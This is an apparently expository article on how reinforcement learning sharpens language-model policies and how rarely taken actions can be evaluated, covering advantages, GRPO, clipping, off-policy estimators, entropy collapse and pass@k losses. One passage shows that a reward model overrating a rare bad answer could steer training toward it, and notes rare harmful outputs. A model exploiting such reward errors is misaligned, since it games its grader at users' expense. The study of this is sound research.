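# Evaluating actions a trained policy almost never takes

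## Policies, support and the three ways of scoring an action

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make decisions. The system takes an action, its surroundings or a grader return a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning as a standard late stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. Training often makes the system settle on a few actions and take them nearly every time. This leaves almost no data about the alternatives, some of which may be better than the usual actions and some much worse. The problem is how to estimate the value of an action that a trained system almost never takes.

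A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given situation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. A language model is a stochastic policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a sampling program draws one.

In work on language models, an "action" can be a single token or a whole response. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as an action and the prompt plus all earlier tokens as the state. The probability of a whole response is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes a coarser view that many methods adopt, in which the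 prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and every prompt is a separate one-step problem (a "contextual bandit"). The choice affects what counts as rare, because a response can be unlikely even if none of its tokens is. For example, a response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.0066.

### Values, advantages and a small example

Rewards may arrive at many steps, and the usual aim is to maximise their expected sum, often with later rewards discounted by a factor between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, defines the state value V(s) as the expected sum when the system starts in state s and follows its policy throughout. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected sum when the system first takes action a and only then follows its policy. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of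 Policy Gradient Methods*, define the advantage of an action as the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average in that state. The advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, always sum to zero. Q is defined even for actions the policy never takes. An action with a probability of one in a billion has a Q value as definite as that of the most likely action, but there is little or no data for estimating it.

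Suppose a language model faces one prompt with four possible answers. Each answer is one action, and can be treated as one token long when a calculation needs the probability of a single token. The true reward is the score a careful grader would give. The reward-model score comes from a learned approximation of that grader.

| Answer | Probability | True reward (Q) | Advantage | Reward-model score |
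|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9899 | 0.8 | +0.006 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.2 | −0.594 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.0 | +0.206 | 0.6 |
| D | about 0.000000001 | 0.0 | −0.794 | 3.0 |

The state value is the probability-weighted average of the true rewards, 0.794, and answer A alone supplies 0.792 of it. The policy almost never gives C, the best of the four answers, or D, a bad answer that the reward model overrates, so neither visibly affects the averages. The policy's expected reward computed from the reward model's scores is also 0.794, differing from the state value only in the fifth decimal place. A check of average scores would therefore miss the reward model's errors of 0.4 on C and 3.0 on D.

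Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, has the same limitation. It is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, entropy is 1.386 for four equally likely answers and zero when one answer is certain. The example policy has an entropy of 0.057, so it is nearly deterministic. B contributes 0.046 of that and C less than 0.001, so removing C would barely change the total.

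Murphy calls a method on-policy if the actions it learns from must come from the current policy, and off-policy if they may come from any policy, including human demonstrations. An on-policy method can't learn directly about C until the policy produces it, whereas an off-policy method can use an example of C from another source. Training for language models is often called on-policy but is off-policy in practice. As Qi and colleagues explain, one program generates the responses and another computes the updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they run the same model. Many systems also reuse a batch of responses for several updates, during which the policy becomes different from the one that generated them.

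### Support and effective support

The support of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero. Formally, all four answers are in the support. A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Because an exponential is never zero, a softmax leaves some probability, however small, on every word in the vocabulary, as *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) points out. The gaps in raw score need not be large to make a probability very small. A score 9.2 below A's gives C its one chance in ten thousand, and a score 20.7 below A's gives D its one in a billion.

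*Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) uses support in this strict sense, defining one policy as having support for another if it gives positive probability to every action with nonzero feedback that the other might take. When this condition holds, suitably reweighted data from the first policy give an unbiased estimate of the other's value. An unrestricted softmax policy satisfies the condition for any target policy, so the example policy would in principle generate adequate data on C and even on D. But an unbiased estimate is correct on average over infinitely many datasets, and an evaluator has only one finite dataset.

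Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, draw the practical distinction. Many correct answers, they note, lie so far out in the tail of a model's distribution that finite sampling will effectively never reveal them. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and outcomes with p far below 1/n rarely show up. Wu and colleagues apply the formula to the combined probability of all correct responses to a question, but it holds equally for one action. For C and a group of eight samples it gives 0.0008, so C appears in about one group in 1,250. B appears in about one group in 13, and D in one in 125 million.

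Even large samples often miss C. With 16 samples per prompt, C appears in one group in 625, and with 64, in one group in 157. With 8,192 samples, one of the larger budgets Wu and colleagues used to test mathematical reasoning, an evaluator would have a 56% chance of seeing C at least once. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 samples.

Effective support, the set of actions likely enough to appear, is defined only for a given number of samples. For the example policy, it contains only A at eight samples, A and B at a thousand, and A, B and C at a hundred thousand. D stays outside it at any number of samples practical for an ordinary evaluation.

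Sampling settings can also shrink support in the strict sense. A common setting, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p and discards the rest. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, evaluates its model with top-p at 0.7. With that setting, A would be the only possible answer to the example prompt, and B, C and D would each have a probability of exactly zero. A statement about what a model "can" produce should therefore specify the sampling rule as well as the model.

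### The group-relative update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used update for language models. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DAPO*), and a grader gives each response a reward. The group's average reward estimates the state value, and the estimated advantage of a response is its reward minus that average. Every token in a response receives the advantage of the whole response.

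*DeepSeekMath* also divides the difference between the reward and the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies as the step that changes what the training optimises. Consider a group of eight with seven As and one C. The mean is 0.825, so C has an estimated advantage of +0.175 and each A has −0.025. With a B in place of the C, the mean is 0.725, B has −0.525 and each A has +0.075. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the +0.175 and the −0.525 into +2.65 and −2.65, so a lone answer that is slightly better than the rest gets an advantage of the same size as a lone answer that is far worse. The undivided difference preserves the sizes, and Qi and colleagues give it as the typical estimate.

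In the example, about 92% of groups of eight contain only A and so provide no such contrast. All the rewards in these groups are equal, so every estimated advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. *DAPO* describes the same loss of signal for prompts that the model always answers correctly, and its training procedure discards such groups and samples more prompts.

The advantage gives the direction of the change, and a probability ratio measures how far the change has gone. The ratio is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. On fresh responses the two policies are the same, so the ratio is 1, apart from numerical differences between the generating and updating programs. It moves away from 1 as further updates use the same responses. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch of responses,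 while *DAPO* made sixteen.

To keep those later updates from going too far, most systems use the clipping rule of *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The training objective for each token is the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × advantage, and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

Here "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearer endpoint. If the advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to raise the token's probability further. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability disappears once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. Other updates can still move the token's probability, because clipping does not impose a hard limit.

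The usual value of ε is 0.2. *DAPO* keeps 0.2 for the lower side but uses 0.28 for the upper, because the range is proportional to the starting probability and so leaves unlikely tokens little room to rise. At ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the edge at 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the edge is at 1.08, which is above 1, so the upper limit never applies. *UP* (2026) calculates that with the wider setting, the token at 0.01 can gain 0.0028 before the rule blocks the update. Answer C, at 0.0001, can gain 0.000028.

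### What each scorer takes in and gives out

The group-relative update scores only the responses that the policy has just produced. An evaluator can use old records, a critic or a reward model to score C or D without waiting for the policy to produce them.

A log records situations, the actions that some policy took in them, and the rewards that followed. The policy that produced the log is the logging policy, and the policy whose value an evaluator wants to know is the target policy. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the standard way to get from one to the other, inverse propensity weighting. With π for the target policy, μ for the logging policy, and N records of a situation x, an action a and a reward r, the estimate is

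(1/N) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

The fraction is the importance weight. It raises the influence of actions that the target policy takes more often than the logging policy did, and lowers the influence of the others. The method takes the log and the two policies' action probabilities and returns one number, the estimated value of the whole target policy. To score a single action, one sets the target policy to always choose it. The method uses only observed rewards, so it needs no theory of why some actions earn more than others. This also makes the estimate depend on whether the action appears in the log. Each recorded C would have a weight of 10,000, but a log without any C would give it an estimated value of zero.

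*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies the method to language models. The action is the entire response, and the importance weight compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the logged text. Landesberg and Narayan also note that off-policy evaluation usually assumes nobody can run the target policy, whereas anyone can run a language model cheaply and the expensive part is expert judgement of the output. An evaluator can therefore generate fresh responses and score them with an automatic judge calibrated on a small number of expert labels. If the policy is near-deterministic, however, almost all of the fresh responses will be A, the action it usually takes.

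A critic is a learned function that predicts future reward. Some critics estimate V from a state, and others estimate Q from a state and an action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a V critic for language models that takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the expected remaining reward at each token. Its training targets come from the current policy's responses, so they change as the policy changes. This critic can score an action even though it doesn't take one as input. Appending a token to a text leads to one known next state, so the critic's estimate for the longer text, plus any immediate reward, is an estimate of Q for that token.

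Many language-model developers now do without critics. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons: the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. Critics are central elsewhere in reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, which Murphy classes as off-policy, the system takes the action with the highest estimated Q. Such a critic returns an estimate for every action it can take as input, including actions for which there is no data to correct a mistaken estimate.

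A reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one score for the response as a whole. Unlike a critic, it grades finished text and makes no forecast of what a particular policy will do next. Developers usually train it on human comparisons: an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In the model that Liu and colleagues describe as standard, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, the probability that response y beats response z is

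1 / (1 + exp(−(score of y − score of z)))

Given the scores in the example, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer A to B about 65% of the time and D to A about 90% of the time. Few annotators are likely to have compared D with A, because the policy almost never produces D. In this formula, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all four would not change the predicted choices. The shift would not affect the group-relative update either, because subtracting the group mean removes it.

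Some tasks need no learned grader. *DAPO* trains on mathematics problems with known answers and gives +1 if the final answer matches and −1 otherwise. If such a checker covered the example, the first C to appear would receive its correct reward at once, and the remaining difficulty would be getting the policy to produce a C.

### Uses of the scores

The most immediate use is to improve the policy. A result that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to Kakade and Langford, the performance difference lemma, relates the values of any two policies to the advantages of one of them. For a one-step problem it reduces to

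V(new) − V(old) = Σ new(a) × A(a)

where the sum runs over all actions, new(a) is the new policy's probability for action a, and A(a) is its advantage under the old policy. The weights are the new policy's. An action's advantage therefore matters in proportion to how often the new policy would take it, however rarely the old one did. If training moved 0.1 of probability from A to C, the expected true reward would rise from 0.794 to 0.814. If it moved the same amount from A to D, the expected true reward would fall to 0.714. Judged by the reward model, the move to C looks like a loss of 0.02 and the move to D like a gain of 0.22. Errors on actions that contribute nothing to today's average can thus decide which way the policy goes next.

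In other settings the aim is to judge a candidate policy before anyone deploys it. Douglas and colleagues name medicine, digital advertising and recommendation, where live experiments can be costly or unethical, or can give people a worse service. Their running example is a streaming platform that must choose what to put in the most prominent slot on a user's home page. The firm keeps revising its recommender and tests each candidate on the logs of an earlier one. A candidate that recommends much the same items is easy to judge but would change little, while the log often has little data on the items favoured by a candidate that might be a real improvement, because the old system seldom showed them.

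Rare failures can also be harmful. D lowers the example policy's expected reward by less than a billionth of a point, so it is negligible for most training purposes. But a service that answered the prompt a billion times would give D about once on average. This doesn't matter if D is merely a useless answer, but if D is an instruction that gets someone hurt, the operator needs to know how bad it is and how often it will occur. The operator can't learn either from the policy's average reward. Further training or a slightly different prompt can also make D more frequent.

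## How training drives alternatives towards zero probability

In the example, the standard update lowers the probability of answer C, although C is better than A. That probability keeps falling for a long time even if the algorithm is given every answer's exact reward, and C is less likely to recover if the algorithm has to estimate the rewards from samples.

### The gradient for one action

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradient methods, which move the model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The direction is easiest to work out if the parameters are simply the raw scores that enter the softmax, called logits, with one logit z(a) for each action. A small increase in z(a) raises a's own probability at the rate p(a) × (1 − p(a)) and lowers the probability of each other action b at the rate p(a) × p(b). In a one-step problem the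 expected reward V is the sum of p(b) × Q(b) over all actions, so its slope with respect to z(a) is

p(a) × Q(a) − p(a) × V = p(a) × A(a)

The gradient for an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage. Agarwal and colleagues prove the same result for tasks with many steps, with an extra factor for how often the policy reaches the state. The table shows the gradients for the example and the effect of one gradient update with a learning rate of 1.

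| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Gradient for the logit | Relative change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9899 | +0.006 | +0.0059 | +0.01% |
| B | 0.01 | −0.594 | −0.0059 | −1.17% |
| C | 0.0001 | +0.206 | +0.00002 | −0.58% |
| D | about 0.000000001 | −0.794 | −0.0000000008 | −0.58% |

A's logit rises about 287 times as much as C's. Softmax probabilities depend on how the logits compare with one another, so C's probability falls even though its logit rises. The best and worst answers lose probability at almost the same rate, because both are so rare that their own advantages have almost no effect.

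C starts to recover only when B has become rarer than C. As long as the policy gives B fairly often, A's reward is above average, so A gains probability instead of C. Under exact gradient ascent from the starting point in the table, C's probability drops to about two in a million, a forty-fifth of its initial value, before it rises. C overtakes A after roughly 2.5 million steps at a learning rate of 1. This fits the general result of Agarwal and colleagues, who prove that gradient ascent on a softmax policy reaches the best policy in the limit, provided that training starts from every state with nonzero probability. They conjecture that convergence can be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

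Their theorem assumes exact gradients, which average over every action. In practice the algorithm has only samples, and C, with a probability of two in a million, would appear in about one of every 56,000 groups of eight. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of a single sampled token on the logits. Leaving aside the probability ratio and clipping, a sampled token with probability p moves its own logit by (1 − p) times its advantage, and the logit of every other token v by −p(v) times the same advantage. If the policy did produce a C, C's logit would therefore get almost the full push of 0.206. The average gradient contains the factor p(a) because the policy samples action a with only that probability.

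A different algorithm, the natural policy gradient, removes that factor and changes each action's logit in proportion to that action's advantage alone. The update would then be +0.206 for C and +0.006 for A. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with exact gradients, the number of steps this method needs does not depend on the number of states or actions. Using it on C would still require an estimate of C's advantage.

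### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

The gradient for a whole prompt can also vanish. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove an upper bound on its size, with rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × g × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the response in tokens, and g measures how strongly the model's logits change with its parameters. The standard deviation is that of the rewards across the policy's possible responses to this prompt. The bound does not depend on the expected reward, so a prompt on which the policy does badly can have almost no gradient.

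In the example, the standard deviation is 0.060, and almost all of it comes from B, the bad answer. If training moved B's probability to A, the standard deviation would fall to 0.002. That would leave very little signal on this prompt to change the policy, even though the policy would still score 0.2 less than it could.

A near-deterministic policy is a special case of this result. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand equally poor answers has the same problem. Razin and colleagues thought near-determinism was unlikely to matter for language models, "barring extreme cases". However, they studied the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5, before developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks at scale. The later runs described below often end with policies that are very close to deterministic.

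Common training methods don't prevent vanishing gradients. Razin and colleagues show that the clipped objective of Proximal Policy Optimization has the same gradient as the unclipped one at the start of each round of updates, so that gradient vanishes too. The Adam optimiser rescales gradients for the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with the others. In the researchers' experiments on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, three had many prompts with poor rewards that hardly varied, and reinforcement learning had limited effect on those prompts. Progress was also extremely slow in controlled experiments that ruled out poor exploration as the cause.

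In supervised training, by contrast, showing the model C as the correct answer gives C's logit a push of 1 − p, or 0.9999, which is about 49,000 times the policy gradient in the table. Razin and colleagues found that, on some datasets, reinforcement learning after a short supervised phase on as few as 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached when the supervised phase had covered every prompt. Supervised training helps only if somebody already has a good answer to show the model.

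### What a finite group misses

A group-relative update moves the policy only if the rewards in the group vary, and it may do so without having seen some of the correct answers. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens when a checker simply marks each response right or wrong. Let m be the probability that a response is correct, t the probability that it belongs to some rare set of correct responses, and N the group size. The probability that the rewards vary and the group contains nothing from the rare set is

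(1 − t)^N − (m − t)^N − (1 − m)^N

The first term is the probability that all N responses miss the rare set. The formula then subtracts the probabilities of the two cases in which such a group produces no update. Either every response is correct but of a common kind, with probability (m − t)^N, or every response is wrong, with probability (1 − m)^N.

If the policy gets a prompt right half the time, and one percentage point of that comes from an unusual method, then m = 0.5 and t = 0.01. For a group of eight, the three terms are 0.923, 0.003 and 0.004, and subtracting the last two from the first gives 0.92. So 92% of groups on this prompt change the policy without containing an example of the unusual method.

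The probability that a group changes the policy without including the rare method rises and then falls as groups get larger. With two responses it is 0.49, because half of all such groups contain two right or two wrong answers and so don't change the policy. It peaks at 0.917 with seven responses, when nearly every group has mixed rewards but few include the rare method. Larger groups include the rare method more often, so the probability drops to 0.72 at 32 responses, 0.28 at 128, and below 0.01 at about 500.

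For rarer answers, the risk peaks at a larger group size. Suppose a checker accepts A and C in the running example and rejects B and D. With groups of eight, only about 8% both move the policy and miss C, mainly because 92% contain only A. Larger groups contain a B more often, so more of them move the policy, and the risk climbs to about 95% at a group size of 460. It doesn't fall to 50% until the group size is near 7,000. A developer who enlarges the groups from 8 to 64 to get more signal from this prompt therefore increases the number of updates made without a sample of C.

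Missing C would matter less if C's probability stayed where it was. Plyusov and colleagues analyse what happens to it in a simplified model, where each action has its own logit and a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Action i's logit changes in proportion to

p(i) × (R(i) − S)

where R(i) is the reward, counted as zero for actions outside the sample, and S is the sum of probability times reward over the distinct actions in the sample. Suppose a group contains several As and one B. S is then 0.98, A's logit rises by 0.020, B's falls by 0.020 and C's falls by 0.0001, all multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the group size. With that multiplier set to 1, the combined probability of the correct answers A and C goes up by 0.0004, while C's own probability drops by 2%. Nearly all of that drop comes from A's rise, through the softmax. The direct reduction in C's logit is about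 200 times smaller. A chart of training accuracy would show only the improvement.

### The simulation and the group-size sweep

Plyusov and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulation with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The correct actions together started with 63% of the probability, and one of them was about seven times as likely as each of the others. They ran 1,000 training steps at each group size, doubling from 2 to 131,072, and averaged the results over four random seeds. They measured the total probability of correct actions and how much of the correct actions' original probability remained. The second measure counted only losses, so a gain by one correct action could not offset a loss by another.

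The total rose for every group size. Survival was high for small groups, collapsed for intermediate ones and was high again for the largest. Only groups of 131,072, larger than the number of actions, kept survival near 100% throughout. The thresholds depend on the starting distribution, so they are little guide to the group sizes at which survival would collapse in a language model. The learning rate was also ten times that of the earlier simulation the researchers had adapted, though they report the same pattern at the original rate over 50,000 steps.

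Plyusov and colleagues then trained a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO at five group sizes. The table gives average results on six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy, and pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of 256 attempts. For the last column, they collected 1,263 correct solutions that had low probability under the model before GRPO training, and measured how much the training lowered their probability per token.

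| Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

A rise of 0.68 means that the typical probability of a token in these solutions about halved. The results for both pass@256 and rare solutions are worst at a group size of eight, a common choice. This matches the rise and fall in the formula, but the evidence comes from one sweep on one model, and the formula can't predict which group size should give the worst result.

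Missed alternatives can't fully explain why pass@k falls. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a small model to navigate mazes and accepted only one route for each maze, so no prompt had a second correct answer that training could make less likely. The model's success over many attempts still often dropped early in GRPO training before recovering. Some of the loss must therefore come from training on one prompt affecting another, for example when updates from the training mazes lower the probability of the right route through a maze the model hasn't seen.

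### Giving easy prompts less weight

The remedy in *F-GRPO* multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of correct responses)^γ

where γ is a setting, usually 0.5. In a group of eight with seven correct responses, the multiplier is 0.35. With one correct response it is 0.94. The trainer can't know which correct answers a group has missed, but a group full of correct responses mostly repeats what the policy already does, and the weighting limits how far such a group can concentrate the policy further. It needs no extra samples.

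With groups of eight on Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 in mathematics rose from 64.1 to 70.3 for GRPO, from 69.3 to 72.5 for DAPO, and from 73.2 to 76.8 for CISPO, a variant that clips the probability ratio directly. Pass@1 rose by about one point for GRPO and DAPO and stayed level for CISPO. Plyusov and colleagues report gains in pass@256 for all nine combinations of three models and three methods, though the gain for DAPO on Qwen3-4B was only 0.3 points.

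Part of the benefit comes from smaller updates. Ordinary GRPO reached a pass@256 of 69.2 in mathematics when the learning rate was cut to match the average effect of the weighting, compared with 64.1 at the usual learning rate and 70.3 with the weighting. The weighting did more on tasks outside mathematics, where it raised pass@256 from 55.9 to 63.3, while the lower learning rate reached only 57.9. The untrained model scores 70.5 on mathematics, so the weighting roughly restores the breadth that GRPO had removed. On a prompt where C never appears, the weighting slows C's decline but can't make C more likely.

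### Entropy collapse as a covariance

Developers can see the same process by monitoring the policy's entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without any measure to keep entropy up. Entropy fell steeply at the start of training and then more slowly towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in test performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

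Their explanation starts from the slope of entropy with respect to one logit, which is −p(a) × (log p(a) + H), where H is the current entropy. *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the derivation step by step. Multiplying each slope by the change in that logit and adding up gives, for a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log p(a), change in z(a))

The covariance is an average over actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. When the logits of likely actions rise more than those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Under the policy gradient, z(a) changes by the learning rate times p(a) × A(a), so entropy falls when the actions the policy already prefers also have the higher advantages.

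In the running example, one exact step at a learning rate of 1 lowers the entropy, which starts at 0.057, by about 0.0005. Half of that drop comes from A's gain and half from B's loss. C is a rare action with a positive advantage. The formula's term for such an action raises entropy, but here it does so by only 0.00000002, which is more than 10,000 times too small to offset the drop.

Cui and colleagues tested this account by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and measuring both sides of the equation. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy fell fastest, then settled at a lower but still positive level, so entropy kept falling. Easier prompts had higher covariances. This makes sense if the model starts out fairly well calibrated, since its most likely answers to easy questions are usually right, and reinforcing them both raises the score and narrows the policy.

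They also fitted a curve relating test performance R to entropy H across their runs:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. At zero entropy the curve gives a ceiling of b − a, which suggests that a model improves by losing entropy and stops improving when none is left. Fits to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with average errors of about one percentage point. But Cui and colleagues note that other groups saw different patterns with other models or with data from another policy. Jin and colleagues found a clear exception when they held a model's entropy near its starting level with an adjustable entropy bonus. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of the run whose entropy collapsed. So entropy loss usually accompanies improvement when nothing is done to maintain entropy, but models can improve without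 it.

The covariance formula is also a poor guide to what a particular update will do, though it seems to get the overall direction of a training run right. It assumes that each action in each situation has its own logit, whereas a language model computes all its logits from shared parameters. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the formula's estimates with measured changes in entropy during GRPO training on three models and found correlations between about 0 and 0.05. Their own token-level estimate, which accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position, reached about 0.4.

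Entropy does not have to fall, either. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), on training models to act as agents, derives the same identity and points out that entropy rises whenever the covariance is negative. It also gives conditions under which penalizing poorly rewarded responses lowers the probability of every response in the group, including the good ones, because the responses are so similar that making one less likely makes the others less likely too.

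### Which tokens lower entropy

Jin and colleagues trace most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others. A policy mostly samples tokens it already favours, so this usually makes a likely token likelier. A negative advantage does the reverse, which usually takes probability away from a likely token. *EntroPIC* (2025) likewise proves that positive samples reduce entropy and negative samples increase it.

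To test this, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the positive-advantage tokens or only the negative-advantage tokens. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the positive-only model, slightly below the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO, and at 0.884 in the negative-only model. In mathematics, the negative-only model was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on a single attempt (42.7% against 45.0%) but solved more problems given 64 attempts (73.5% against 71.3%). The positive-only model did worse than ordinary GRPO on both measures. Hao and colleagues ran a similar comparison, and entropy again collapsed with positive samples alone and stayed high with negative samples alone.

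Updating the model more times per batch of responses speeds up the process. Jin and colleagues split each batch into parts and updated the model once per part. With ordinary GRPO, the final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Less varied training data also lowered entropy.

According to Hao and colleagues, the effect on entropy depends on the token's probability as well as the sign of the advantage. Rewarding a likely token or penalising a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token or penalising a likely one raises it. A token counts as likely if its probability is above exp(−H), where H is the entropy at that position. For the example policy this threshold is 0.94, so only A counts as likely.

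This makes the example prompt an exception to the finding about positive tokens. About 99% of the total push of 0.0059 on A's logit comes from penalising sampled Bs. Samples of A contribute almost nothing, because A's advantage is tiny and its probability is already close to 1. At a learning rate of 1, penalising a sampled B raises A's logit by about 0.59 and C's by only 0.00006, so A gains all the probability that B loses and some of C's. Correcting a rare mistake can therefore narrow the policy further on a prompt where it is already nearly deterministic.

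## What sharpened models lose, and how it is measured

Sharpening usually raises a model's score on a single attempt, so ordinary test results don't reveal any loss of alternatives. To find such losses, researchers sample many responses to each test question from both the original model and the version trained by reinforcement learning, and check every one.

Wu and colleagues count a question as part of a model's "empirical support" if at least one of n responses passes the check. They sort the questions into four groups: solved by both models (kept), only by the trained model (gained), only by the original (lost), or by neither. The usual summary, pass@k, can stay the same even when the set of solved questions changes. On one language benchmark of 50 questions, a 7-billion-parameter model and its trained version each solved 12, but only 10 were the same.

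The comparison counts questions rather than individual answers. If a checker accepts both A and C in the running example, the question counts as kept even after C has disappeared, because A still solves it. The loss of C can show up only if C is the sole accepted answer. In that case, 8,192 samples from the original policy include C 56% of the time. If training cuts C's probability to two in a million, the same number of samples from the trained policy includes C about 2% of the time, so the comparison records a loss slightly more than half the time.

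Chance alone also produces gains and losses. Comparing the original policy with itself would show a loss about a quarter of the time and a gain equally often. Over many questions these errors tend to cancel, so the difference between gains and losses is more informative than either count.

### What zero successes can show

If each response has probability s of passing the check, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on s after zero successes:

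1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 8,192 attempts the bound is 0.00037, or about one in 2,700. C's probability of one in 10,000 is below that, so the policy may still be able to produce C even if it never does in a run of that length.

The bound also applies only to the sampling settings used. Wu and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. This top-p setting rules out C in the example, so the bound would shrink towards zero with more samples, even though the unrestricted policy still gives C one time in 10,000.

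A success can be misleading too, because most checkers test only the final answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that large numbers of attempts make it hard to tell ability from luck, especially when few answers are possible. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of solving a given problem within 1,024 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason.

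### Questions gained and lost

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues report counts for eight trained models. They took 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions, except with OLMo-2-1B, where they took 256. Two of the models are versions of ProRL-1.5B, whose long training run included several measures against entropy collapse.

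| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

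Losses exceed gains in every row. ProRL-1.5B-v2 has 175 losses and 48 gains, which is strong evidence of a real net loss, since chance alone would split the 223 changed questions about evenly. The differences for Phi4, OLMo and OVR are small enough to be due to chance.

The ratio of losses to gains also depends on how much the original model could already do. Before training, the model that became ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 2,563 questions and failed 841. Training lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the failed ones. These rates are much closer than the raw counts, although the failed questions are presumably harder.

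Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles not included in the counts above. The table gives the share of puzzles solved before and after training.

| Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) |
| Family relationships | 14% → 84% | 100% → 88% (1,024 attempts) |
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 attempts) |
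| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% → 88% | 90% → 100% (4,096 attempts) |
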